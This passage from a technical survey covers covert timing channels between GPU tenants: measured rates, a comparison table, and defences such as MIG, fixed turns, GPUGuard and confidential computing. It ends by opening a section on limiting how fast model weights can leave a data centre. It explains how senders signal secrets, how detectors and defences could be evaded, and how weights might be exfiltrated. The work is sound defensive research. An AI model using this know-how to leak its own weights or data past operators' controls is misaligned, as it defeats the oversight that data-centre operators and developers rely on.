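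Letting domains communicate in only one direction is also difficult, as it was for the designers of the Pump. If one domain writes to shared memory and another reads it, the reads change what is in the shared cache, and the writer can detect the change. Sison reports that copying the data between separate buffers during the switch removes this channel but adds 19 to 34% overhead per page. The group is now using a research RISC-V platform that can divide its last-level cache into partitions of different sizes and flush each one separately, which may reduce the overhead of sharing.

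A RISC-V task group is considering whether to add fence.t to the instruction set, but *Time Protection*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, still states that complete time protection is impossible on present hardware. So far, researchers have shown that they can remove timing channels where domains take turns on a core whose hidden state the system can fully reset. That result does not cover tenants who compute at the same time, as they often do on a GPU.

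## 2017 to 2026: Covert channels measured on shared GPUs

GPU tenants often run at the same time, so resetting the hardware between turns doesn't isolate them. Since 2017, researchers have measured covert channels between tenants that share a streaming multiprocessor (SM), a chip, a link between chips, or only the host machine's memory. Each published rate, once corrected for errors, is a lower bound on the channel's capacity.

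Hoda Naghibijouybari, Khaled Khasawneh and Nael Abu-Ghazaleh published an early measurement in *Constructing and Characterizing Covert Channels on GPGPUs* (2017). According to Wang and Oswald, the three researchers first had to work out how an NVIDIA GPU assigns work to its hardware, so that they could run two programs on the same parts of the chip. They then signalled through caches, arithmetic units and memory, and exceeded four million bits per second without errors, more than 40,000 times the Orange Book's threshold for a "high" rate.

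*A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya et al., 2018) listed no other covert-channel study of a GPU. According to the survey, only one program's context could run on a GPU at a time, so an attacker could recover only the final state of another program's leftover data. MPS removes that limit, and the fastest channels since then rely on MPS.

### Tenants on the same SM

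Han and Talbot studied the load/store unit, the part of an SM that handles almost every memory instruction, and found two places where one tenant's reads hold up another's. Across the whole SM, the unit handles only one instruction at a time when it checks whether data is in the L1 cache. It then reads the data from memory banks that serve at most two instructions at a time.

The channel through the cache check peaked at 20 million bits per second on the V100, 27 million on the A100 and 44 million on the H100. The channel through the banks peaked at 11.4, 18 and 29.3 million on the same GPUs. All the error rates were below 1%. At a 1% error rate, capacity is about 8% below the raw rate, so the cache-check channel's capacity on the H100 is at least 40 million bits per second.

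Han and Talbot give two reasons for the rise. Newer chips have more SMs, and each SM can signal a bit in less time. The published rates are totals for the whole chip, so dividing by the number of SMs separates the two effects. On the cache-check channel, the V100 and the A100 each carried about 250,000 bits per second per SM, so the whole gain came from the 28 SMs NVIDIA added to make the A100 faster. The H100 has even more SMs, and each carried about 333,000 bits per second.

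These totals require a sender and a receiver on every SM, which is realistic under MPS because NVIDIA advises programmers to spread their work over as many SMs as possible. In a separate experiment on the H100, Han and Talbot's program slowed another program's matrix multiplication on the same SMs by up to 563 times, far more than signalling requires. They point out that MIG prevents this slowdown by giving each tenant its own SMs. MIG should also block their covert channels, which need both tenants on one SM.

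### Tenants elsewhere on one chip

Tenants on different SMs still share the on-chip network, the L2 cache and the L3 TLB. Wang and Oswald's survey covers a measurement of each. Jaeguk Ahn and colleagues (2021) reached 24 million bits per second through the network, where neighbouring SMs compete for the same connection. Ajay Nayak and colleagues (2021) reached 81,000 bits per second through the L3 TLB of an NVIDIA 1080 Ti under MPS.

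Lukas Giner and colleagues (2024) signalled through the L2 cache from a web page, using the interface that lets browsers run GPU programs. Instead of a hardware timer, they used a thread that counted continuously. Their channel carried 10.9 kilobytes, or about 87,000 bits, per second. A receiver therefore doesn't need ordinary access to the GPU's programming tools, and removing its hardware timer may not stop it.

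The survey's text gives the network and TLB rates in bits, but its summary table gives the same numbers in bytes, which would make the rates eight times higher. The lower rates are safer to cite as what researchers have demonstrated.

### Tenants in separate MIG partitions

MIG instances share the L3 TLB, and *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) demonstrates a covert channel that uses it to send data from one instance to another. Wang and Oswald's table lists the rate as 31.47 kilobytes per second, or about 252,000 bits per second. If the table mistakenly gives bytes for bits here too, the rate was 31,470 bits per second.

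*PAGE404* covers the newer GH200, which puts an NVIDIA CPU and a Hopper GPU on one module so that the GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. Hardware counters track how often the GPU reads each region of that memory. When a count reaches 256, the driver normally moves the page in use into the GPU's own memory. The whole GPU has only 256 counters, which all MIG instances share. A busy tenant can displace a counter that another tenant's page depends on, and the second tenant can tell from the speed of its reads that the page did not move.

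Ravan Nazaraliyev, Yicheng Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh sent messages of 10,000 random bits between MIG instances in this way. They reached 8,500 bits per second at an error rate of 1.5% with one group of counters, and 15,500 bits per second at about 5% with two. The error formula gives capacities of about 7,500 and 11,100 bits per second. The second group of counters raised the raw rate by 82% but the capacity by only 47%, because the error rate also rose. These capacities are approximate because the researchers' error measure also counts missing and extra bits, while the formula covers only flipped bits.

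Using more groups of counters would probably not raise the bit rate much. Each bit requires the receiver to test whether a page moves, and the fastest method the researchers tried ran about 17,000 tests per second. The tests also slow each other down, because the driver has to handle every move. An attacker would need a faster test to go much beyond 15,500 bits per second.

The second channel in *PAGE404* uses the driver, which serves all the tenants and takes longer to move a page when another tenant keeps it busy. The channel carried 8,100 bits per second at 4% error, which gives a capacity of about 6,100 bits per second. It worked in only about half of the runs, so its average capacity over all runs was closer to 3,000 bits per second.

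The counters also keep their values after a program ends. The driver clears them only when a program starts on an otherwise idle GPU, so on a busy shared GPU they may go uncleared for a long time. Time protection requires resetting them between tenants' turns. Because nothing does this, tenants who take turns could in principle still signal through the counters.

The three researchers cite another leak across MIG partitions. Gu and colleagues found that some information crosses the boundary between cache partitions when programs use memory-barrier instructions, which force memory operations to finish in order.

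NVIDIA acknowledged the *PAGE404* findings but told the researchers that it did not consider them a security issue, because the side-channel leakage is coarse-grained and tenants who distrust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers answered in a footnote that their attacks don't require a shared NVLink, and that tenants on servers with several GH200 modules can still delay each other through the driver.

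The researchers are right about NVLink, since one channel runs through the counters and the other through the driver. NVIDIA's point about coarse leakage is stronger, but it applies only to side channels. By timing page moves, the researchers could tell which of 20 language models a neighbour was running with up to 94% accuracy, and could estimate how many tokens a small model had processed to within about five. They did not recover any prompt or key. A cooperating sender, however, can choose which bits to transmit, and at 7,500 bits per second it could send a 256-bit key in about a thirtieth of a second.

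### Tenants on GPUs that NVLink connects

Giving each tenant a separate GPU does not always slow the channel. *Spy in the GPU-box* describes a channel between two P100 GPUs in a DGX-1, NVIDIA's eight-GPU server. NVLink lets a program on one GPU use memory on another, and the GPU that owns the memory caches the data. The receiver ran on one GPU but kept its data on the sender's GPU, so both tenants competed for that GPU's L2 cache.

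The published rate is 3.95 megabytes per second with a 1.3% error rate, averaged over 1,000 runs, though megabits seem more likely than megabytes. Each read took the receiver 630 to 950 clock cycles, and a P100 runs at up to about 1.5 billion cycles per second. Using four parts of the cache at once, with one read at a time in each, would therefore allow six to nine million reads per second. That is enough for 3.95 million bits per second, but 3.95 megabytes, or 31.6 million bits, would require several bits from every read.

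Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, built a covert channel from contention on NVLink, which connects the GPUs. The receiver timed small copies between two GPUs while the sender either made copies over the same link or stayed idle. The channel carried 70,590 bits per second with 4.78% error on V100s in Google's cloud, and 60,710 with 1.86% error on the P100s of a DGX-1. Adjusted for errors, the rate was slightly higher on the older P100s, at about 53,000 bits per second compared with 51,000 on the V100s. The V100s may have gained little because three links connect each pair of them, while only one connects the P100s. Zhang and colleagues found that a single link is more prone to contention.

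They also built a channel using the performance counters NVIDIA provides for measuring NVLink traffic. Some of these counters include other users' traffic. This channel was much slower, at 1,880 bits per second with 7.5% error on the V100s, because reading the counters takes a long time.

In both NVLink studies, the tenants could use memory on each other's GPUs. Zhang and colleagues assumed that several users shared one virtual machine or one server. When they put the two tenants in separate virtual machines, neither could compete for the other's link, so the timing channel no longer worked. By reading the traffic counters from the second virtual machine, they could still identify, about 88% of the time, which of 50 animated characters the first was rendering. They didn't test a covert channel in this arrangement, but a cooperating sender could presumably produce a clearer pattern than a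 rendering program does.

### Tenants who share only the host's memory

GPUs without an NVLink connection still use the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* reports the slowest rates on record for a GPU covert channel. On a server with two processors and six recent NVIDIA GPUs, a 512-bit message arrived without errors at 20 bits per second, and three 200-bit messages had error rates of 1 to 2%. At 50 bits per second, one message had an error rate of 0.5%, which is probably one wrong bit in 200. At 100 bits per second, about 9% of the bits were wrong.

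The capacity is about 48 bits per second for the message sent at 50 bits per second and 56 for the one sent at 100, so doubling the speed added only about 8 bits per second. The first figure could easily be several bits per second too high, because its error rate is estimated from a single wrong bit.

The receiver's sampling rate limited the channel. The receiver took about 800 readings per second when undisturbed, but only about 340 while the sender was active. That left about 17 readings per bit at 20 bits per second, and about three at 100. Faster sampling could raise the channel's bit rate. Using several signal strengths instead of two to send more bits per signal looks less promising. In a test with five strengths on another machine, a single reading carried 0.86 bits, less than the one bit that a clean on-off signal carries.

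### The rates side by side

The table below lists the measured rates beside the Orange Book's threshold of 100 bits per second. Where the units are unclear, it gives the lower possible rate. A dash means that Wang and Oswald give no error rate.

| What the tenants share | Source | Raw rate, bits per second | Error | Multiple of the Orange Book's 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same SMs, total for the H100's 132 | Han and Talbot | 44,000,000 | under 1% | 440,000 |
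| The same SMs, total for the A100's 108 | Han and Talbot | 27,000,000 | under 1% | 270,000 |
| The same SMs, total for the V100's 80 | Han and Talbot | 20,000,000 | under 1% | 200,000 |
| Caches, arithmetic units and memory | Naghibijouybari and colleagues | over 4,000,000 | none | over 40,000 |
| On-chip network | Ahn and colleagues | 24,000,000 | – | 240,000 |
| L2 cache, from a web page | Giner and colleagues | 87,000 | – | 870 |
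| L3 TLB, under MPS | Nayak and colleagues | 81,000 | – | 810 |
| L3 TLB, across MIG | *TunneLs for Bootlegging* | 31,470 | – | 315 |
| Page counters, across MIG | *PAGE404* | 8,500 | 1.5% | 85 |
| Page counters, two groups | *PAGE404* | 15,500 | about 5% | 155 |
| Driver, across MIG | *PAGE404* | 8,100 | 4% | 81 |
| Another GPU's L2 cache, over NVLink | *Spy in the GPU-box* | 3,950,000 | 1.3% | 39,500 |
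| NVLink, V100 | Zhang and colleagues | 70,590 | 4.78% | 706 |
| NVLink, P100 | Zhang and colleagues | 60,710 | 1.86% | 607 |
| Host memory | *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* | 20 | 0–2% | 0.2 |
| Host memory, faster signalling | the same | 50 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Host memory, fastest signalling | the same | 100 | about 9% | 1 |

On a single chip, the rate usually falls as tenants share less. Tenants on the same SMs of an H100 reach a total of 44 million bits per second. The rate drops to tens of thousands through the L3 TLB and roughly ten thousand through the GH200's page counters. Between separate GPUs that share only host memory, it is tens of bits per second, about a millionth of the H100 figure. This is the only case in which the rate is at or below the Orange Book's threshold. None of these reductions in sharing closed every channel.

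The NVLink channel between two P100s, which used a remote cache, was more than a hundred times faster than any channel measured across MIG partitions on one chip. This comparison uses the lower reading of the NVLink channel's units and of the rate for the L3 TLB. The leak depends on which hardware both tenants' requests pass through, and NVLink can route requests from two chips into one cache. Moving a tenant from a MIG partition to its own GPU may therefore make the leak worse if tenants can place data in each other's GPU memory.

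Newer hardware has not reduced the problem either. The best whole-chip rate that Han and Talbot measured more than doubled between the V100 and the H100, and the GH200 introduced page moves that depend on counters all its tenants share. The estimated capacity of the link between GPUs, however, was about the same on the P100 and the V100.

Smaller differences in the table mean less, because the teams used different chips and put different amounts of effort into each channel. Few groups do this work, and Abu-Ghazaleh co-wrote four of the studies in the table. A resource that has a low rate or is missing from the table may have been studied less.

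### Noise and placement outside the laboratory

The researchers controlled both ends of every channel and mostly kept other programs away. *Spy in the GPU-box* describes its test environment as quiet, and the team that measured the host-memory channel checked that no unrelated GPU jobs were running. In a real data centre, other tenants would add errors. If they raised the H100 channel's error rate from 1% to 25%, its capacity would fall from 40 million bits per second to about 8 million. At an error rate of 49%, its capacity would be about 12,700 bits per second, which is more than that of the GH200's page counters in the laboratory. Noise would matter more for the host-memory channel, where an error rate of 40% at 100 bits per second would leave a capacity of about three bits per second.

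The sender and receiver can also avoid noise by waiting for a quiet hour or, as *Spy in the GPU-box* proposes, by occupying the hardware themselves so that the scheduler has no room to run anyone else's jobs there. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep Gligor's assumption that only the sender and receiver are running.

Published rates also exclude setup time. On the host-memory channel, the first transmission was no more accurate than guessing, because the receiver had not yet learned which readings meant a 1. On the GH200, the sender and receiver first have to settle on the same group of counters. Setup time matters for a short message but hardly at all for a long one. Differences between machines probably matter less to a covert channel than to a side channel, because a cooperating sender can transmit a few known bits for the receiver to calibrate itself. *PAGE404*, which used a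 side channel, trained its model-recognition program on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, where its accuracy was only 72%.

Getting the sender and receiver onto the same hardware is a bigger obstacle, and none of these studies addressed it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already done so and cited earlier work in public clouds, including attacks on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in containers. For their own test across virtual machines, they rented a machine with four GPUs and created both tenants themselves.

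Faster channels need the sender and receiver to be placed closer together. The fastest need both tenants on the same SMs under MPS, which a stranger can't get if the operator reserves MPS for processes that trust each other. The host-memory channel only needs two GPUs that use the same memory controller, which is much easier to arrange for an attacker who can rent many machines. Senders that run longer are also easier to find. A program that runs for an hour gives the receiver little time to find it, but an AI service may stay on the same GPU for weeks.

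## 2019 to 2026: Removing or slowing covert channels on GPUs

An operator can remove every covert channel inside a GPU by giving the whole chip to one tenant. This removes even the fast channels that Han and Talbot measured, because no second program runs on the chip. However, any capacity the tenant doesn't use is wasted, and most other defences try to recover some of it.

### What separate GPUs still share

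Tenants on separate GPUs in one server still share its main memory and often its PCIe switches. If they run in containers, they also share the GPU driver. NVLink adds another shared path unless the operator keeps the tenants in separate virtual machines, and even then the traffic counters can reveal some activity.

Giving each tenant a whole server removes these paths too, but it wastes more capacity, since a tenant that needs three GPUs on an eight-GPU server leaves five idle. Separate servers still share a network, a power supply and cooling. If a tenant's job spans several servers, its packets queue in the same switches as other tenants' packets, and a sender can lengthen those queues at will. Researchers have signalled between two programs on one machine through a GPU's temperature, at under nine bits per second. Heat passes much more weakly between neighbouring servers, so a thermal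 channel across a rack would probably be even slower.

### Separate memory controllers and constant footprints

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* tests two defences for GPUs that share only the host's memory. In this channel, the sender's GPU writes to many pages of host memory. This causes the server's IOMMU, which checks and translates the addresses devices use, to perform page walks that compete with the receiver's reads at the memory controller.

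One defence puts the tenants on different memory controllers. On a server with two processors, the receiver's typical read time was 845 nanoseconds, and a busy neighbour raised it by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when they didn't. With the receiver on the second processor, the increases were 381 and 0.3 nanoseconds.

The 0.3-nanosecond shift may be due to chance. If it is real and single readings vary by about 30 nanoseconds, the formula for a small signal in Gaussian noise gives about one bit every 70 seconds at the receiver's 800 readings per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about five hours. The study does not measure the placement's drawbacks, but one is that a server with two controllers could host only two tenants who distrust each other, even if it has six GPUs.

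In the other defence, a tenant with a secret pads its transfers so that they always touch the same number of pages. An attacker then tried to tell small transfers from large ones, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.94 without padding, 0.76 when the tenant padded to 64 mebibytes (MiB, about a million bytes each), and 0.53 at 256 MiB. It scored 0.55 on two identical transfers, so at 256 MiB it did no better than when there was no difference to detect. The accuracy of an attacker that retrained against the padding fell from 96% to 47%. With only about 33 trials per condition, the 95% interval for the 47% figure runs from 35% to 56%, so the attacker may still have a small advantage.

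Padding of this kind protects a tenant that wants to keep its secret, but it doesn't stop a covert channel, because the sender controls its own transfers and would not pad them. The padding would have to come from software the tenant can't control, such as the driver, much as Lampson's supervisor would add spurious disk traffic. It would also have to hold the transfer rate steady, because at a footprint of 128 MiB, each additional gigabyte per second of the neighbour's traffic added 3.8 nanoseconds to the receiver's reads. The driver would therefore have to keep total traffic constantly at the highest rate a sender could reach, and every tenant would lose that bandwidth.

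Switching off the IOMMU also removed the signal. But the IOMMU restricts each device to the host memory it may use, so switching it off to stop a slow leak could let a device read other host memory directly.

### Fixed turns

Time protection isolates programs that take turns on an ordinary processor, but NVIDIA's default time-slicing scheduler offers no such protection. Kim, Lim and colleagues found in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* that the scheduler caps each turn at about two milliseconds and ends it early if the program's kernel finishes. The length of a program's turns therefore reveals how long its kernels run.

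They measured those turns with an empty loop that takes 2.5 milliseconds without interruption. This is slightly too long for a single turn, so the GPU has to interrupt the loop, give the neighbour a turn and then finish the loop. Any time beyond 2.5 milliseconds is the neighbour's turn plus about 0.2 milliseconds of overhead. When the neighbour's kernels lasted half a millisecond, the loop took about 3.2 milliseconds. From a long series of these readings, a classifier identified which of 20 image-recognition models the neighbour was training, with an average score of 94%. When the number of other programs on the GPU varied a lot, the score fell to 50% in the worst case.

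A cooperating sender could encode data in the length of its kernels. In the team's tests, kernels of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 milliseconds gave clearly different readings, so each reading could carry two bits. At about five milliseconds per reading, the channel would carry roughly 400 bits per second, four times the rate the Orange Book called "high". The sender and receiver would not need to compete for any cache or memory.

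Kim and colleagues suggest giving every application the same number of fixed-length slots through Kubernetes. Equal slots close the channel only if the GPU stays idle for the rest of the slot when a kernel finishes early. The system also needs the flushing and padding that time protection uses.

Flushing the H100's largest cache, the 50-megabyte L2, takes little time. The faster version of the chip can move about three terabytes per second to and from its memory, so writing back a cache full of modified data takes about 17 microseconds, and refilling it takes about as long. Together they use 1.7% of a two-millisecond turn. The slower version moves about two terabytes per second and takes about 25 microseconds each way.

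Reloading a model takes far longer. If each tenant has 40 gigabytes of model data and the operator clears the memory between turns, loading the data takes about 0.6 seconds over the H100's PCIe link, which carries at most 64 gigabytes per second. To keep reloading below 5% of GPU time, each turn needs about 12 seconds of useful work. One program in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* streamed model data to its GPU at about 58 gigabytes per second, and at that speed each turn would need about 13 seconds. A chat user whose request arrives just after their provider's turn ends would wait more than 12 seconds for the first word, and with four tenants the wait could exceed 36 seconds.

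The operator can avoid reloading by keeping every tenant's data in GPU memory, in separate regions. Two 40-gigabyte models would fill the H100's 80 gigabytes and leave no room for working data, so this suits smaller models.

Unused turns are the larger source of lost GPU time. Suppose two tenants take equal turns, and each has work for only 30% of its turns. The GPU then sits idle 70% of the time. A work-conserving scheduler would give the empty turns to a third program, such as a batch job, and could keep the GPU almost fully busy. But the batch job would run faster whenever the tenant with the secret was idle, so a sender in that tenant could leak the secret by choosing when to be idle.

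An operator can recover part of the loss by fixing a better schedule in advance. Each tenant in this example needs only 15% of the GPU's time, so if the operator gives each one a fixed 20%, five tenants fit on the chip and keep it busy 75% of the time. A tenant with a burst of work then has to wait for its own turns, because it can't borrow anyone else's. The operator also can't adjust the shares to recent demand without creating a new signal.

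### Rare scheduling decisions

A scheduler that reassigns idle time leaks less information if it does so rarely. With two tenants and two-millisecond turns, the sender gets a turn every four milliseconds and can use it or leave it empty. If the scheduler gives empty turns to the receiver, the sender can signal 250 bits per second. With turns of 12.5 seconds, the sender can signal only one bit every 25 seconds, or 0.04 bits per second, which is below the Orange Book's audit threshold of 0.1 bits per second.

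The lower figure holds only if the scheduler decides at the start of each turn. If the scheduler instead hands over the GPU as soon as the sender stops, and the receiver can time the handover to the millisecond, the sender can choose among about 12,500 moments to stop. Each turn then carries up to 13.6 bits, and the rate rises to about 0.5 bits per second.

A cluster scheduler can reassign whole GPUs in the same way. If it does so on a fixed ten-minute schedule and the receiver can see at most 16 different outcomes each time, the event-count bound is four bits per ten minutes, or about 0.007 bits per second. A 256-bit key would take at least 10.7 hours to leak.

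The true figure may be higher, because an attacker with many accounts could watch many GPUs at once. If the scheduler decides every ten minutes whether to assign each of 1,000 GPUs to one of the attacker's accounts, the bound becomes 1,000 bits per decision, or about 1.7 bits per second. The scheduler can lower this figure by limiting how many assignments change at once.

The calculation also assumes that tenants affect each other in no other way. On a server whose GPUs share a memory controller, the host-memory channel could carry about 48 bits per second, some 7,000 times the 0.007 that the bound allows. Rate limiting at the scheduler therefore works best where each tenant has its own servers and the operator wipes each machine before reassigning it. A wipe of several seconds is acceptable because it happens at most once every ten minutes.

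### Hardware partitions

MIG closes the channels that need two tenants on the same SM. According to Kim and colleagues, it also hides a tenant's turns from tenants in other partitions, but the operator has to stop attackers from starting programs inside the victim's partition.

MIG still leaves the GH200's page counters and driver shared. *PAGE404* proposes dividing the counters among the partitions and isolating the driver for each one. Dividing the counters should need little extra hardware, though it would slow some programs. Each of the 256 counters covers a two-megabyte region, so with seven partitions, each would get 36 counters and could track 72 megabytes of heavily used host memory at a time. If a program used more, fewer of its pages would move to the GPU.

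The driver is harder to isolate. NVIDIA's vGPU software, which shares a GPU among virtual machines, gives each machine its own driver, but it doesn't support Arm-based systems such as the GH200. The separate drivers also go through one manager on the host, and *PAGE404* warns that the delays may move there. It cites *MIGraine*, which found a leak through page faults between MIG partitions even when each belonged to a separate vGPU.

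Partitions also waste capacity. On an 80-gigabyte A100, the operator allocates memory in units of ten gigabytes, so a tenant that needs 12 gigabytes gets 20 and leaves eight idle. Other tenants can't use a tenant's idle SMs either. If the operator resizes partitions as demand changes, every resize is a scheduling decision that other tenants can observe, and the event-count bound applies again.

### Why simultaneous tenants are harder to separate

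When tenants run together, every queue and link they share has to reserve a fixed portion for each tenant and leave it unused when that tenant is idle. Gray partitioned one bus this way, but a GPU has many such resources, and some are easy to overlook.

Elvinger and colleagues ran a small language model on an H100 beside a program that only slept. The sleeping program used almost no computing power or memory bandwidth, but its threads held about 3% of the registers on each SM. One of the model's kernels needed more than the remaining 97%, so it had to wait until the sleeping program finished. The 90th-percentile time per token rose from 7.5 to 16.6 milliseconds. A sender could signal this way without reading any memory.

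In another test, an arithmetic-only program doubled the running time of a program copying data on the same SMs. Each SM can start at most four groups of instructions per clock cycle, and the arithmetic program was already starting 3.99.

Separating the SMs does not solve the problem, and it also slows the model. The copying program slowed Llama 3.1 8B by up to 30% even though the two had separate SMs. Confining the model to 64 of the H100's 132 SMs had already raised its time per token by 19%, from 14.2 to 16.9 milliseconds.

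Fair sharing doesn't close the channel either. Han and Talbot suggest changing how an SM chooses between memory instructions, so that a program that started earlier can't starve one that started later. That would fix the starvation, but a fair queue still serves the receiver faster when the sender makes no requests, and the receiver can measure the difference.

Researchers also don't know everything that needs reserving. Han and Talbot worked out from thousands of timings that, on the A100 and H100, a starved memory instruction gets through only after waiting about 16,384 cycles, and then only when the SM's clock reaches a multiple of that number. The V100 doesn't show the effect, so a defence built around one generation's behaviour may fail on the next.

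NVIDIA's security hardware is equally opaque. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to infer what several of its processors do by intercepting messages between the software and the chip. NVIDIA engineers said in a talk that one processor proves the GPU's identity, but the company's patents assign that job to another.

GPU researchers can't add a reset instruction to a commercial chip the way others did to an open RISC-V core, so GPUs lack the hardware-software contract that time protection needs.

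### GPUGuard and TLB-pilot

*GPUGuard* (2019) describes a system that lets programs share an SM until a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of simple tests, detects contention that looks like a covert channel. A second component, called Tangram, then separates the programs. According to the dissertation *Security of Graphics Processing Units (GPUs) in Heterogeneous Systems*, the system can place programs in separate security domains at different levels of the chip, so they keep sharing whatever is safe.

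GPUGuard detected all the contention in its tests and raised false alarms in 8.5% of cases. Separating the programs reduced performance by 8% to 23%, but there was no slowdown when GPUGuard detected nothing. Even when separated, programs ran 69% to 96% faster under GPUGuard than under a system that made them take turns. If a false alarm slows innocent programs as much as a real attack does, their average slowdown is about 0.7% to 2%, far less than if hardware were permanently reserved.

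GPUGuard's weakness is its detector. Perfect detection in a test covers only the attacks tested, and a sender that knows how the detector works can signal with smaller bursts and repeat them. The switch between sharing and separation may also carry information. Gray's bus changed modes according to a random bit, but GPUGuard changes modes in response to the programs' behaviour. A sender could trigger the switch on purpose, and a receiver that noticed the change in its own speed would learn a bit. The operator could reduce this leak by keeping programs separated for a long time after every alarm.

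Detectors also need to monitor both tenants. *PAGE404* notes that defences based on performance counters would probably miss an attacker in another MIG partition, because MIG gives each partition its own counters. It suggests monitoring all the partitions from the host instead.

*TLB-pilot* (Di, Hu and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different attack, in which one program slows others by filling the TLBs they share. The software assigns programs to groups of SMs with separate last-level TLBs. Before a program's kernels start, it profiles the program to decide how many SMs the program needs. Under attack, it raised the system's total throughput by an average of 60.6% over ordinary MPS.

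The same placement would close a covert channel through those TLBs, but it wouldn't separate the L2 cache or memory bandwidth. It also can't work fully on a chip such as the A100, where all the SMs share one L3 TLB. And if the number of SMs a program gets depends on its recent behaviour, a sender can alter its neighbour's allocation by changing its own behaviour. TLB-pilot is a sensible protection against slowdowns but a much weaker one against deliberate leaks.

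### Coarser clocks and random delays

Fuzzy time hid accurate clocks from programs on DEC's VAX. A GPU equivalent would have to make several sources of time less precise. Han and Talbot's sender and receiver both read the GPU's global clock to determine when each bit began, and the channel through the memory banks worked with time slots as short as four microseconds. Without the global clock, the sender could transmit a known pattern for the receiver to align with. To time its reads, the receiver could use a thread that counts continuously, as the attack from a web page did.

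When programs take turns on NVIDIA's Ada Lovelace chips, the GPU's clock and counting threads already stop during other programs' turns, which is close to the virtual time that Lipner described. Kim and colleagues got around this with a function in NVIDIA's programming library that measures elapsed time to half a microsecond, including other programs' turns. They suggest restricting the function or making it less precise, but they expect attackers to find other timing methods. For example, the receiver's CPU program has its own clock and can record when each kernel finishes.

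Restrictions also have to hold on machines that the attacker controls. After a 2018 attack, NVIDIA allowed only privileged users to read its GPUs' performance counters. According to Kim and colleagues, another team then installed an older driver that lacked the restriction on a virtual machine. The team could then read the counters and infer details of the neural network that another virtual machine was training on the same GPU.

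Random delays would have to be very large to slow the fastest GPU channels enough. Han and Talbot's channel through the H100's cache check uses 44 million slots per second across the chip. Under the formula for a small signal in Gaussian noise, reducing it to one bit per second would require random delays that vary by about 2,800 times the delay the sender causes. If the sender slows a read by 100 nanoseconds, that is about 0.3 milliseconds. Ordinary GPU memory reads take well under a microsecond, so no tenant would accept such delays.

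Random delays make more sense for rare operations that are already slow, such as starting a job or moving a page from host memory. A one-second delay is tolerable when a job runs for an hour.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects a tenant's data from whoever controls the machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 in confidential computing mode encrypts the commands, programs and data that travel over PCIe between the GPU and a protected virtual machine. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its NVLink traffic, but NVIDIA's later B100 encrypts both.

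Encryption doesn't close timing channels, because it hides the contents of memory but not how busy the memory is. A sender inside the protected environment can already read the secret, and it can flood an encrypted memory unit as easily as an unencrypted one. Gu and colleagues also point out that the GPU can only compute on plaintext, so the protected environment must at some point hold the secret in a form the sender can use.

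*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a white paper on running AI models in protected environments, lists side-channel attacks on a chip's isolated memory among the "systemic" risks, which come from the underlying hardware and software. It notes that some of these risks may fall outside the threat model, and recommends watching for newly published vulnerabilities and installing patches promptly. Patches can fix a faulty access check but can't remove a queue that two tenants share.

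The technology still helps indirectly:

- **Exclusive use.** Gu and colleagues tested a setup in which one protected virtual machine has a GPU to itself. This removes the on-chip channels, but the credit belongs to the allocation and not to the encryption.
- **Performance counters.** Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe chips that switch off measurement features during a confidential computation. This would block a receiver that reads the counters, though not one that uses a clock.
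- **Known code.** The GPU and virtual machine can prove which software they are running, so an owner can insist on audited code. This resembles Van Vleck's proposal to certify programs before they see secret data. The paper warns that a protected environment usually includes libraries from outside suppliers, any of which could be the sender.
- **Staging buffers.** Confidential H100s pass their PCIe transfers through an encrypted staging buffer. In the host-memory experiments, transfers through an ordinary staging buffer produced no signal. Confidential mode might therefore weaken that channel, but its buffer works differently and would need its own test.

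### How operators allocate GPUs in 2025 and 2026

Cloud providers commonly rent individual GPUs to different customers, and schedulers pack unrelated jobs into one server, according to *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*. Giving each customer a whole GPU closes the fastest channels but leaves the host's memory shared. Running two workloads on one GPU at the same time is much less common, which Elvinger and colleagues attribute to unpredictable performance. The usual practice is therefore safer than MPS mainly because customers dislike slowdowns. If better schedulers make shared GPUs predictable, operators will have a stronger reason to put several tenants on each one.

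The best way to isolate tenants who share a chip depends on the hardware. On the GH200, *PAGE404* describes a MIG partition inside a container as the strongest isolation available between tenants. Services such as Google's Kubernetes Engine can manage the allocation. On other machines, vGPU software can give each tenant a virtual machine. Wang and Oswald call MPS unsuitable for multi-tenant systems, which is right when tenants distrust each other.

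NVIDIA similarly told Kim and colleagues that such attacks are hard to eliminate entirely without significantly reducing performance, and recommended MIG and confidential computing for highly privacy-sensitive work. In 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* found that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had confidential H100s in production, but that no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode.

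A customer can request a whole GPU but has little control over the rest of the server. The host-memory researchers could switch off the IOMMU on their own workstation but not on machines other people administered. The operator also chooses which memory controller each tenant uses, and only the operator knows which customers share a server.

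## 2024 to 2026: Limiting how fast model weights can leave

An operator can close a covert channel inside a GPU only if it knows the channel exists, but a cap on how much data leaves the building works without that knowledge. If a data centre's cables can carry only a gigabyte a day to the outside, an attacker who controls every machine inside still can't send more than that over them. Lampson remarked in 1973 that bounding a leak would be easier than closing it. This approach suits model weights because they are so large. The weights of a leading model fill several terabytes, whereas an encryption key fits in a single network packet.

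### An upload limit for weights

The discussion starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. RAND published an interim version in 2023 and the final one in 2024. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, estimates how feasible each one is, and defines five security levels. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), would have to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

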